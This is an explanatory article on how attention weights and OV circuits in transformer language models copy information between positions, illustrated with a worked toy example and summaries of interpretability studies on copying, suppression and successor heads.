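# How attention weights govern information copying in transformer models

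## What does one row of an attention matrix do?

Attention moves information between positions in a text within a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. For each position, the model computes a set of attention weights, one for every position it can draw on. These weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If an earlier word has a weight of 0.9, its content is multiplied by 0.9 before being added to the content from the other positions. A word with a weight of 0.001 contributes almost nothing. The weights for a whole text form a square table called the attention matrix, in which each row holds the weights for one position that receives information, and each column corresponds to a position the information comes from.

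The idea comes from machine translation. Translation networks usually encoded a source sentence as one fixed-length vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead had their network compute new weights over the source words for each word of the translation. Their network was still recurrent, processing a sentence word by word. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence, used only attention to relate positions to each other, and named the resulting model the transformer.

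### The parts of the model

A transformer processes text as tokens, units that are often short words or fragments of longer ones. For each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token. It then passes through a stack of layers, 96 in the largest version of GPT-3 (2020), and each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

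A feed-forward layer, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The other kind of layer, attention, is the only component that takes input from other positions (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at each position by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model then turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Without attention layers, the prediction at each position could depend only on the token there. After "Aunt", the model could offer names that often follow "Aunt", but it could not draw on the name that the text used twenty words earlier.

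Each attention layer contains several attention heads, each with its own learned matrices and its own table of weights. The base model of 2017 had eight heads per layer and a residual stream 512 numbers wide, and each head worked with vectors of 64 numbers. Vaswani and colleagues used more than one head because each head outputs an average, which blurs the information it combines. Eight heads can take eight different averages of the same text. In their description, the layer joins the eight results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matrix can be cut into blocks, one per head, so that each head multiplies its result by its own small matrix and adds it to the stream independently. The output is exactly the same, which justifies studying one head at a time.

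### From vectors to weights to an output

Write x_i for the vector a head reads at position i, which is the residual stream after a normalising step that rescales it. The head multiplies x_i by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

Each position has a query, which represents the information it needs, a key, which other positions' queries are compared against, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Jurafsky and Martin first present a simplified version of attention that compares the vectors x_i and x_j directly. In that version, a position usually matches itself best, because few vectors are as similar to x_i as x_i itself. Separate query and key matrices remove this bias, so a head can match "Aunt" with names instead of with "Aunt".

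To find out how well position j matches position i, the head takes the dot product of query and key (multiply the two vectors component by component, then add up) and divides by the square root of their length d. This is the attention score:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

Dividing by √d keeps scores from growing with the size of the head. Suppose the components of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the d products then has variance 1, their sum has variance d, and a typical raw score is of size √d, which is 8 when d is 64. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push the next operation, the softmax, into a region where its gradients, which training uses to adjust the model, almost vanish. The division brings the variance back to 1. This argument applies to a model at the start of training. A trained head can still produce large scores, and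 many do.

A language model generates text from left to right, so position i may draw only on positions up to and including itself. The causal mask enforces this by replacing s_ij with minus infinity wherever j is greater than i (real code often uses a very large negative number instead). The mask is necessary because training has the model predict every next token of a passage at the same time, and without it, each position could draw on the very token it is meant to predict. The mask also means that as the text grows, each new token adds a row to the bottom of the matrix without changing the weights already computed.

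The softmax now turns the scores of row i into weights. It takes the exponential of each score, which makes every number positive, and divides by the row's total:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik), with k running over all positions up to i

Since exp(−∞) is 0, masked positions get a weight of exactly 0. Every visible position gets something, however little. What remains is to use the weights. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up, then multiplies the result by its output matrix:

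r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

output at position i = W_O r_i

Finally, the model adds this output to the residual stream at position i. The 2017 formula softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V computes r for all positions at once, where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores in a row. The ratio of the weights on positions j and k in row i is always exp(s_ij − s_ik), so adding 10 to every score in the row leaves the weights unchanged. A score of 4 may therefore receive nearly all the weight if the other scores in its row are much lower, but almost none if they include 7 and 8.

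The result r_i is also a weighted average of the values, because the weights are never negative and sum to 1. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, states as a proposition that r_i therefore always lies within the convex hull of the values. Attention weights can select and blend values but cannot amplify them, so r_i is never longer than the longest value in the row. If a head's output is large, the size comes from W_V, W_O or the vectors they act on.

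These formulas don't include the distance between tokens, so a weight of 0.88 scales a value vector by the same amount whether it comes from three tokens back or three thousand. Apart from the mask, they don't include token order either, so a head would treat a shuffled text as the same collection of tokens. Transformers therefore need another source of positional information. The 2017 model added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to the embeddings. Many current models use rotary embeddings, which change the queries and keys according to position just before the dot product, so the score depends on position even where the residual stream contains no positional information.

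### A head with five tokens

In the example sequence "BOS, Aunt, Sally, was, Aunt", BOS marks the beginning of the text. This example uses the row of the last token, which can attend to all five positions. Queries and keys have four components, so √d is 2. The dot products of the last query with the five keys are 0, 2, 8, 0 and 2, and dividing them by √d gives scores of 0, 1, 4, 0 and 1. Values in this head have two components.

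| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | 1.00 | 0.016 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Aunt | 1 | 2.72 | 0.044 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.044) |
| Sally | 4 | 54.60 | 0.880 | (2, 0) | (1.760, 0) |
| was | 0 | 1.00 | 0.016 | (0, −1) | (0, −0.016) |
| Aunt | 1 | 2.72 | 0.044 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.044) |
| Total | | 62.03 | 1 | | (1.76, 0.07) |

The result is (1.76, 0.07), which is nearly 0.88 times Sally's value of (2, 0). The 0.07 in the second component comes from the other four positions, and it would be larger if "was" didn't cancel part of what the two "Aunt" tokens contribute. This is a peaked row, meaning that most of its weight is on one or a few positions and its entropy, a measure of spread, is low. It is peaked because Sally's scaled score is 3 higher than the next highest, which makes Sally's weight exp(3), or about 20, times that of either "Aunt".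 Without the division by √d, the difference would have been 6 and Sally's weight would have been 0.994.

Positions in a row compete for weight. If we also mask out "Sally" and change nothing else, the remaining scores are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the weights become 0.134, 0.366, 0.134 and 0.366. The weight on each "Aunt" rises from 0.044 to 0.366, although neither its key nor the query has changed, and the result is now about (0, 0.60). So an explanation of why a position received a large weight has to include the scores of the other positions. The method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) breaks down individual scores into interpretable parts but does not directly explain how those scores compete, which the paper lists as a limitation.

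Kamath and colleagues also studied the real counterpart of the toy sequence. Their prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off in the next sentence, just after a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes it with "Sally". They traced a strong connection from the position of the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit at the end of the prompt, and found that a small set of heads carried it, whereas the toy example uses one row of a single head.

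### Rows and columns in a heat map

Researchers usually display an attention matrix as a heat map, with queries down the side, keys along the top, and darker or brighter cells for larger weights. To fill in the toy head's matrix, we assume that each of the first four queries has equal scores for all the keys it can attend to, so its weight is spread evenly over them.

| Query ↓ / Key → | BOS | Aunt | Sally | was | Aunt | Row sum |
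|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Aunt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sally | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| was | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Aunt | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.880 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 1 |
| Column sum | 2.10 | 1.13 | 1.46 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 5 |

Each row of an attention matrix shows where one position gets its content, while each column shows which positions draw on a given one, and how heavily. Each row sums to 1 because softmax divides it by its own total. The columns are not normalized, so a column's sum can range from almost zero to the number of rows, which it reaches if every position puts all its weight in the same place. The sum of the whole matrix always equals the number of rows.

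The mask leaves the upper-right triangle empty, which biases any comparison between columns in favor of earlier tokens. BOS has the largest column sum here, even though no query matched it better than the other tokens. It is visible in all five rows and is the only choice in the first, whereas the last "Aunt" is visible only in its own row. Anyone who ranks tokens by the attention they receive has to account for this bias.

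Some attention matrices don't have the triangle. Bahdanau and colleagues printed some of the earliest of these heat maps, with a row for each French word of a translation and a column for each word of the English source. Nothing was masked because the whole source sentence was available from the start. Most of the weight ran along the diagonal, but it ran backwards for "European Economic Area", which is "zone économique européenne" in French. The row for "zone" peaked at "Area", the next row at "Economic", and the third at "European". Other rows split their weight between words. To translate "the" in "the man", the network needed to draw on both words because the French article depends on the noun that follows.

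A full heat map becomes unwieldy at a few hundred tokens, so newer tools compress it. *HeadVis*, by Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), colours each token in the text by the largest weight in its row, and a keystroke switches to the largest weight in its column. Pointing at a token shows the positions it attends to. The colouring doesn't show how the rest of the row's weight is distributed.

### In what sense this is copying

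The head copies content from "Sally" to the last "Aunt" without removing it from "Sally". Elhage and colleagues describe heads as "moving" information, but a head only reads at the source position, which doesn't reduce what the residual stream there carries into the next layer. If ten later positions each put a weight of 0.88 on "Sally", each would receive 0.88 times the value vector for "Sally".

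The copy is inexact in other ways. It is partial, since W_V reduces the residual stream at the source to a much shorter vector, from 512 numbers to 64 in the 2017 model. That vector is scaled down if its weight is below 1 and mixed with whatever the other positions in the row contribute. W_O then changes its form. Suppose the toy model's residual stream has three components, and W_O turns a result (a, b) into (0, a, b). If the stream at the last "Aunt" was (1, 0, 0) before the head acted, it is (1, 1.76, 0.07) afterwards. The old content remains, and the new content is added to it in directions determined by W_O. The row therefore controls how much is copied from each position, while W_V and W_O determine what is copied and in what form.

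A head copies from a position, which can hold information about more than its own token. After the first layer, the residual stream at "Sally" may also contain what earlier heads have written there, such as the fact that the preceding token was "Aunt". Luger and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a passage about a trip to Zambia. A head at "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia-related content into the stream at "a", which helped raise the attention score. The heat map labels the column only "a", so readers can't tell from the label that the position also holds content about Zambia.

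## What is copied from a position that receives weight?

Once the row has set a position's weight, W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from it. Substituting v_j = W_V x_j into the formula for the head's output brings these two matrices together:

output at position i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V x_j)

The weight A_ij is a single number, so multiplying by it before or after applying the matrices gives the same result. For a whole text, Elhage and colleagues write the head as A ⊗ W_O W_V, where the tensor product ⊗ indicates that the two factors act on different dimensions of the data. A combines vectors across positions without mixing their components, while W_O W_V, or W_OV for short, applies the same transformation to the vector at each position separately. They call the path through W_OV the head's OV (output-value) circuit, and the path through W_Q and W_K, which produces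 the weights, its QK (query-key) circuit. This division is still standard. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the QK part as determining where a head attends and the OV part as determining what it transmits.

In the toy head, W_O turns Sally's value of (2, 0) into (0, 2, 0). Every position that attends to "Sally" then receives (0, 2, 0) multiplied by its attention weight, so the weight affects the vector's length but not its direction. A weight of 0.88 gives (0, 1.76, 0), and a weight of 0.1 gives (0, 0.2, 0).

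The attention pattern A is easy to inspect because anyone can plot it, but W_OV is harder. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls W_OV the "opaque half" of a head because nothing in training makes a coordinate of a value vector correspond to something a person could name. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by expressing W_OV in terms of tokens.

### Freezing the weights

The softmax makes the weights a complicated function of the text, so W_OV is hard to study by itself. Elhage and colleagues get around this with a thought experiment in which they run the model twice on the same text, recording every head's attention matrix the first time and reusing those matrices the second time instead of computing new ones. If the model has only attention layers and the normalising step is set aside, the second run has no nonlinear steps, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

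For a model with one layer, the whole calculation then fits on a line. Let t_j be a vector with a 1 in the place of the token at position j and zeros elsewhere, W_E the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix. With h running over the heads,

logits at position i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W^h_OV W_E) t_j

The first term is the direct path, through which the current token affects the prediction without attention. Each remaining term is the contribution of one earlier token through one head, and the terms add up. A model with two layers also has terms in which a second-layer head copies what a first-layer head has already copied. In these terms, the attention matrices of the two heads multiply, and so do their OV matrices. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, removing all these terms made little difference to the loss, though they suspected that such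 terms matter more in larger models.

Freezing attention makes each head linear in the vectors it reads, but an ordinary language model as a whole remains nonlinear because its MLP layers are nonlinear. Freezing also leaves out everything the QK circuit does. If we replace "Sally" with "Betty" in the frozen toy head, "Betty" gets the same weight of 0.88. In a real run, its key would be different and its weight might be too.

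### What a head cannot pass on

W_OV takes in and produces vectors as wide as the residual stream, but everything it copies must fit into a smaller value vector in between. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used as a test case, the matrix is 768 by 768 but has a rank of only 64. The remaining 704 dimensions of the residual stream don't affect what a given head copies, so if the vectors at two positions differ only in those dimensions, the head copies the same thing from both. The head's output also lies in a 64-dimensional subspace that is the same for every text. Elhage and colleagues report that a head is typically 1/10 to 1/100 as wide as the residual stream.

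Some signals use far less than the 64 dimensions available. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, split W_OV with the singular value decomposition:

W_OV = Σ_k s_k u_k v_kᵀ, with k running from 1 to 64

Each term reads the residual stream along one direction, v_k, and writes along one direction, u_k, with strength s_k. Some heads in GPT-2 small steer a later head away from a repeated name. In one of these heads, a single term fed into the later head's query more strongly than the other 63, by five standard deviations. Deleting the strongest term from a head usually reduced the later head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14%, a sizeable effect for one dimension out of 64.

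Because each head reads its own small subspace, heads with similar attention weights may copy different things. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared heads in one layer of a language model, most of which were at least weakly involved in attending to the previous token. The heads tended to read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones. The paper calls these effects very weak, so the evidence is only suggestive.

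### The full OV matrix and skip-trigrams

The bracket in the one-layer formula is the translation into tokens that makes W_OV readable:

M = W_U W_O W_V W_E

M has a column for each token the head might attend to and a row for each token the model might predict. The entry M(out, source) is how much the logit of "out" changes if the head puts all its weight on "source", assuming the position holds only that token's embedding. In the simplest sense, a head copies if attending to a token raises the logit of that token, so that the entries on M's diagonal are large and positive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries.

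In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues read the largest entries of M alongside the matching QK entries and found what they call skip-trigrams. These have the form "source … destination out": at the destination token, the model attends back to the source token and raises the logit of "out". Most of them were cases of copying. Some reflected how the tokenizer splits text. For example, " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, but without the space it is two, "R" and "alph". Some heads at "R" attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Other heads had learned associations, such as raising the logit of "nes" at a "K" that comes after "Israel", which begins to spell "Knesset".

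Skip-trigrams also explain a peculiar kind of error. A head's effect is the product of a weight, which depends on the source and the destination, and an entry of M, which depends on the source and the output. No part of the head depends on the destination and the output together. Suppose that a head helps with the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its column for "keep" must then raise both "mind" and "bay", say by 3 and 2. If "in" gives "keep" a weight of 0.6 and "at" gives it 0.5, the head adds these amounts to the logits:

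| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| keep … at | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |

The head raises the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" along with those of the real phrases, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Adjusting the attention weights can't fix this, because the head always raises "bay" by two thirds as much as "mind". Other parts of the model can compensate. A second head could specialise in one of the phrases, or the direct path from "in" could lower the score of "bay". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type, and thought that the head probably still helped the model overall.

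### Testing whether a head copies

M has billions of entries, too many to check by eye, so Elhage and colleagues mainly used its eigenvalues to summarise whether a head copies. An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv. If the eigenvalue λ is a positive real number, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. The tokens might all be plural words, or different capitalisations of a single word. A copying matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many positive as negative ones, and many complex ones. The rank limit keeps the calculation small, because M's non-zero eigenvalues are also those of the much smaller matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what they saw when they read entries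 of M directly.

Positive eigenvalues aren't proof, however. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, P and Q, and this matrix:

| | Source P | Source Q |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of P | 4 | 3 |
| Logit of Q | −2 | −1 |

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive. Yet a head that attends to Q lowers Q's logit by 1 and raises P's by 3, the opposite of copying. This can happen because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (3, −2), are almost parallel, and Q on its own lies along neither. Positive eigenvalues do guarantee copying on average across tokens. The diagonal entries are each token's effect on its own logit, and their sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues, here 4 − 1 = 1 + 2.

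The diagonal test measures how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, or at least puts it among the few that rise most. In the example, it correctly passes P and fails Q. It is stricter, and in some cases too strict. Elhage and colleagues noticed that heads in slightly larger models often copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb endings. Such a head is copying in an obvious sense, but it may never raise the logit of the exact word it attends to. Elhage and colleagues didn't consider any single test robust, and used eigenvalues only as strong evidence. The 2025 paper *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* still bases its spectral analysis of small trained models on the same matrix M.

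Large entries can also be accidents. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, expanded a one-layer model of 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million explicit weights, including those that run through OV circuits, and measured what the weights do on real text. On the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" raised "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Weights like this appear because thousands of tokens share a residual stream only 256 numbers wide, and other paths usually override them. Deleting the 70% of weights that affected the output least raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (a nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms). For some parts of the model, the largest weights were also the useful ones, so size is still of some use as a guide. But a large entry in an OV matrix needs checking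 against text in which the head attends to that token.

### Weight times length

Even with a perfect understanding of W_OV, ranking positions by weight can give the wrong order. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that the size of what position j contributes is the weight multiplied by the length of the transformed vector:

A_ij × ‖W_O W_V x_j‖

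In the following invented row, the position with the largest weight moves the least:

| Position | Weight | Length of transformed vector | Amount moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| dog | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| the | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A heat map of this row would show most of the head's attention weight on the full stop, but more than three quarters of the amount copied comes from "dog".

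Kobayashi and colleagues found something close to this in BERT, a Google model from 2018 that reads text in both directions. Earlier work had reported that BERT's heads put large weights on punctuation and on [SEP], a marker that separates passages. When Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it scaled, on 992 passages from Wikipedia, most of that apparent contribution disappeared. Across heads and texts, the weight on [SEP] and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Common words had shorter vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), but their weights were hardly related to frequency (0.06). BERT therefore reduced the contribution of common words through its OV circuits, and a heat map of attention weights doesn't show this.

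Plots that include the length are usually called value-weighted attention. Elhage and colleagues used them for their diagrams, but with the length of the value v_j rather than of W_O v_j, which is a little cruder because W_O may stretch some directions more than others. They found the plots most helpful for heads that put their weight on a default position with a small value when nothing in the text matches. This pattern is common and is explained later.

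A long vector can still have little or no effect on the model's output. Long vectors can cancel each other, as the contributions of "was" and the two "Aunt" tokens partly did in the toy head. A long vector also has no effect if it lies in directions that no later part of the model uses.

### Heads that copy names, and heads that suppress them

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the first detailed account of copying heads in a real language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small prompts that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with a phrase like "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", and the model ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time. To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a similar prompt about three unrelated people. Three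 heads in layers 9 and 10 mattered most for getting the name right. At the last position in the prompt, these heads, which they called name movers, put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name.

A weight of 0.59 on "Mary" doesn't establish that the heads copy "Mary". To test for copying, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's W_OV and then by W_U, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. This simulates the head giving all its weight to the name. A head's copy score is the share of names that pass. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

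Over 500 examples, the weight a name mover head placed on a name had a correlation above 0.81 with the amount the head wrote in the direction of that name's logit. This is unsurprising given the head's factored form, because the amount would be exactly proportional to the weight if the vector at the name stayed the same. The correlation is below 1 partly because the vector varies with the name and the context. The weight on a name is therefore a fair guide to how strongly a name mover head promotes that name.

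Two more heads, the negative name movers, attended to the names in much the same way but lowered the logit of whatever name they attended to. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the copy score with the sign of W_OV flipped, these two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. A heat map of attention weights doesn't show whether a head is a name mover or a negative name mover, because the two differ in the OV circuit.

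McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what one of the two, head 7 in layer 10, does on ordinary web text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love" as the next word. The head detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head's full OV matrix is almost a copying matrix with the sign reversed. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. For this test, the paper used the output of the first MLP instead of the raw embedding, because it is closer to what a head in layer 10 reads. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases.

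When everything was removed from the head's output except its suppression of tokens the model was already predicting, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. The head improves those predictions overall by reducing unwarranted repetition. It also complicates experiments that delete heads. Deleting a copying head leaves this head with less to suppress, so the measured effect understates the copying head's contribution.

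These findings come from a single small model from 2019, but suppression is common in larger ones. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) examined the OV matrices of six models, the largest of which was Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Of the heads they could assign a function to, 20 to 36% suppressed some relation.

### Copying a property, or something related

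A head can also copy just one property of a word. To choose between "is" and "are", a model needs to know whether the subject, which may be several words back, is singular or plural. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) traced this to one head in layer 13 of a language model. The head writes whether the subject is singular or plural along a single direction, so this part of the copy amounts to one signed value. Later neurons read that direction and make plural verb forms more likely when their activation is positive, and singular forms more likely when it is negative.

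*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found a similar arrangement in Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter research model. There too, a single head copies the subject's number feature to the position where the model predicts the verb, and neurons then promote or suppress particular verb forms. Other components build the feature at the subject's position before the head copies it.

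Other OV circuits turn a token into a related one. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that attend to "Monday" and raise the logit for "Tuesday", and that do the same with numbers and months. Such heads appeared in models of different sizes and architectures, and they rely on shared features that track a number's remainder after division by 10. A successor head fails the diagonal test because its large entries are in the row for the next item, not the same one.

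Elhelo and Geva used this way of reading M to search for heads that implement any of 20 relations. For each relation, they collected pairs of tokens, such as a word and its opposite or a country and its capital, and counted how often a head's matrix placed the second token among the top few for the first. They counted a head as implementing the relation if it succeeded on at least 15% of the pairs. This threshold, chosen by comparison with random matrices, is lenient, so the heads' behavior when the model runs is more convincing evidence. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the score from the weights correlated with what the heads wrote on real prompts at 0.86 for opposites and 0.85 for capitals. The correlation was only 0.36 for giving the last letter of a word, perhaps because some heads behave differently depending on the context.

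They also deleted the heads with the highest scores for a relation and tested the model on questions that need it. These are the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Intact | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Copying a name | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
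| Noun to pronoun | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

Plain copying survives best, which is consistent with the large number of heads that copy. Many heads had several functions. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the classified heads served relations from more than one category, such as translation and general knowledge, but in the largest Llama model only 11% did. The method works poorly for early layers, whose heads mostly write features for later layers to use, and it can find only what a pair of single tokens can express.

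### Copying labels in recent models

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examines what heads copy in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The prompts list sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant experiences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. In Qwen, about ninety heads in the upper layers attend from the end of the prompt to the labels of sentences that match the new one, and copy those labels.

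Each label's position holds both the label and the class of the sentence before it. Gao and Gao separated the two by patching, running the model on one prompt while inserting internal quantities from another. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the answer flipped. Inserting only the values from the swapped prompt, at the label positions in nine upper layers, reproduced 86% of that change in Qwen. When they instead changed one example sentence to the opposite class and kept its label, the effect came mainly through the keys. In the eight heads with the sharpest attention rows, the keys moved the answer by −0.55 nats and the values by only 0.10. So the QK circuit uses the class to help set the weights that pick out the right position, and the OV circuit copies the label from that position but hardly any of the class.

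Qwen also has about two dozen heads that lower the logit of the most recent label, much like the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small. Removing these heads nearly tripled the model's preference for the correct label, but also biased it towards whichever label came last.

No individual copying head was strong. Gao and Gao derive an upper limit on what a head can add directly to the correct label's lead over the other one:

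m × ‖W_OV Δ‖ × ‖w‖ / ρ

Here m is the weight on the matching labels, Δ is the difference between what the positions of the two labels hold, w is the direction in the residual stream that separates their logits, and ρ is the overall size of the stream at the end of the model. The first two factors are the weight and the length of a transformed vector, as in the measure of Kobayashi and colleagues, but restricted to the part that distinguishes the two labels. In Qwen, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a lead of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads, however concentrated their attention weights are.

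In Qwen, only about a third of the effect of the twenty copying heads that Gao and Gao tested reached the logits directly. A quarter to a third went through later attention heads, and about 40% through late MLP layers. The full OV matrix covers only the direct route, because it goes straight from W_O to W_U. In Llama-3.2-3B, blocking the later layers' access to the copied labels didn't weaken the effect, so the direct route seems to be enough in that model.

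## What makes a row peaked or diffuse, and what is each good for?

How evenly a row spreads its weight depends only on the gaps between its scores, because the row's total cancels when we divide one weight by another:

A_ij / A_ik = exp(s_ij − s_ik)

Each extra point of score multiplies the ratio by e, or about 2.7. A high ratio doesn't guarantee a large weight, because the weights of the other positions add up. If one position leads n − 1 equal competitors by a gap Δ, its weight is 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−Δ)):

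| Gap | Ratio to each competitor | Weight in a row of 5 | Weight in a row of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

A gap in scores that makes a short row peaked can leave a long row fairly diffuse, which matters for long texts.

### Temperature

Researchers use a temperature θ to scale the gaps between scores. The softmax divides every score by θ, so the ratio of the weights on positions j and k becomes exp((s_ij − s_ik) / θ). A temperature below 1 widens the gaps and makes the row more peaked, while a temperature above 1 makes it more diffuse. In both cases, the position with the highest score still gets the most weight.

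Dividing the raw dot products by √d gives them a fixed temperature of √d. Training can still lower a head's effective temperature through its weights, since doubling every entry of W_Q doubles every score. *QUEST* (2026) points out that large vision transformers can be unstable despite the division because their scores keep growing.

The lengths of individual queries and keys also affect the weights. If the query of the last "Aunt" in the toy head were twice as long, every gap between scores in its row would double, and Sally's weight would rise from 0.88 to 0.994. If Sally's key were half as long instead, only Sally's score would fall, from 4 to 2, and its weight would drop to 0.50. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) therefore treats query length as controlling how sharp a row is, and key length as controlling how strongly a token attracts different queries.

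To get a diffuse row, we can divide the toy head's scores by 4, which is also what would happen if all its queries and keys were half as long:

| Token | Original score | Weight | Score ÷ 4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Aunt | 1 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Sally | 4 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.37 |
| was | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Aunt | 1 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

"Sally" still has the largest weight, but it is now only about twice the weight of either "Aunt", instead of 20 times. The head's output changes from (1.76, 0.07) to (0.75, 0.22).

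### Measuring the spread

The usual measure of spread is entropy, which Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, define for row i as

H_i = −Σ_j A_ij ln A_ij

Entropy is 0 if one position has all the weight, and ln n if n positions share it equally. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats. Some papers use base 2 and report bits instead (1 nat is 1.44 bits). exp(H_i) is easier to picture because it gives an effective number of positions, which is 10 if ten positions share the weight equally. In the toy head, dividing the scores by 4 raises the entropy from 0.52 to 1.52 nats, so the effective number of positions goes from 1.7 to 4.6 out of 5.

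The maximum weight, 0.88 and 0.37 for the two toy rows, is a simpler measure but ignores how the rest of the weight is distributed. Another alternative, 1 / Σ_j A_ij², also runs from 1 to n but depends more on the largest weights. It gives 1.3 and 4.2 for the same rows.

Entropy can mislead when rows differ in length, because a uniform row has an entropy of 1.6 nats over 5 positions and 6.9 over 1,000. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) uses a normalised version that runs from 0 (all the weight on one position) to 1 (a uniform row). The toy rows score 0.32 and 0.95 on this scale. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) shows how much row length can matter. In its raw data, tokens with diffuse rows seemed to draw on more distant text than tokens with peaked rows, but the difference became much smaller when the comparison used only the first 512 tokens of each response. The paper warns against treating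 entropy as a measure of distance.

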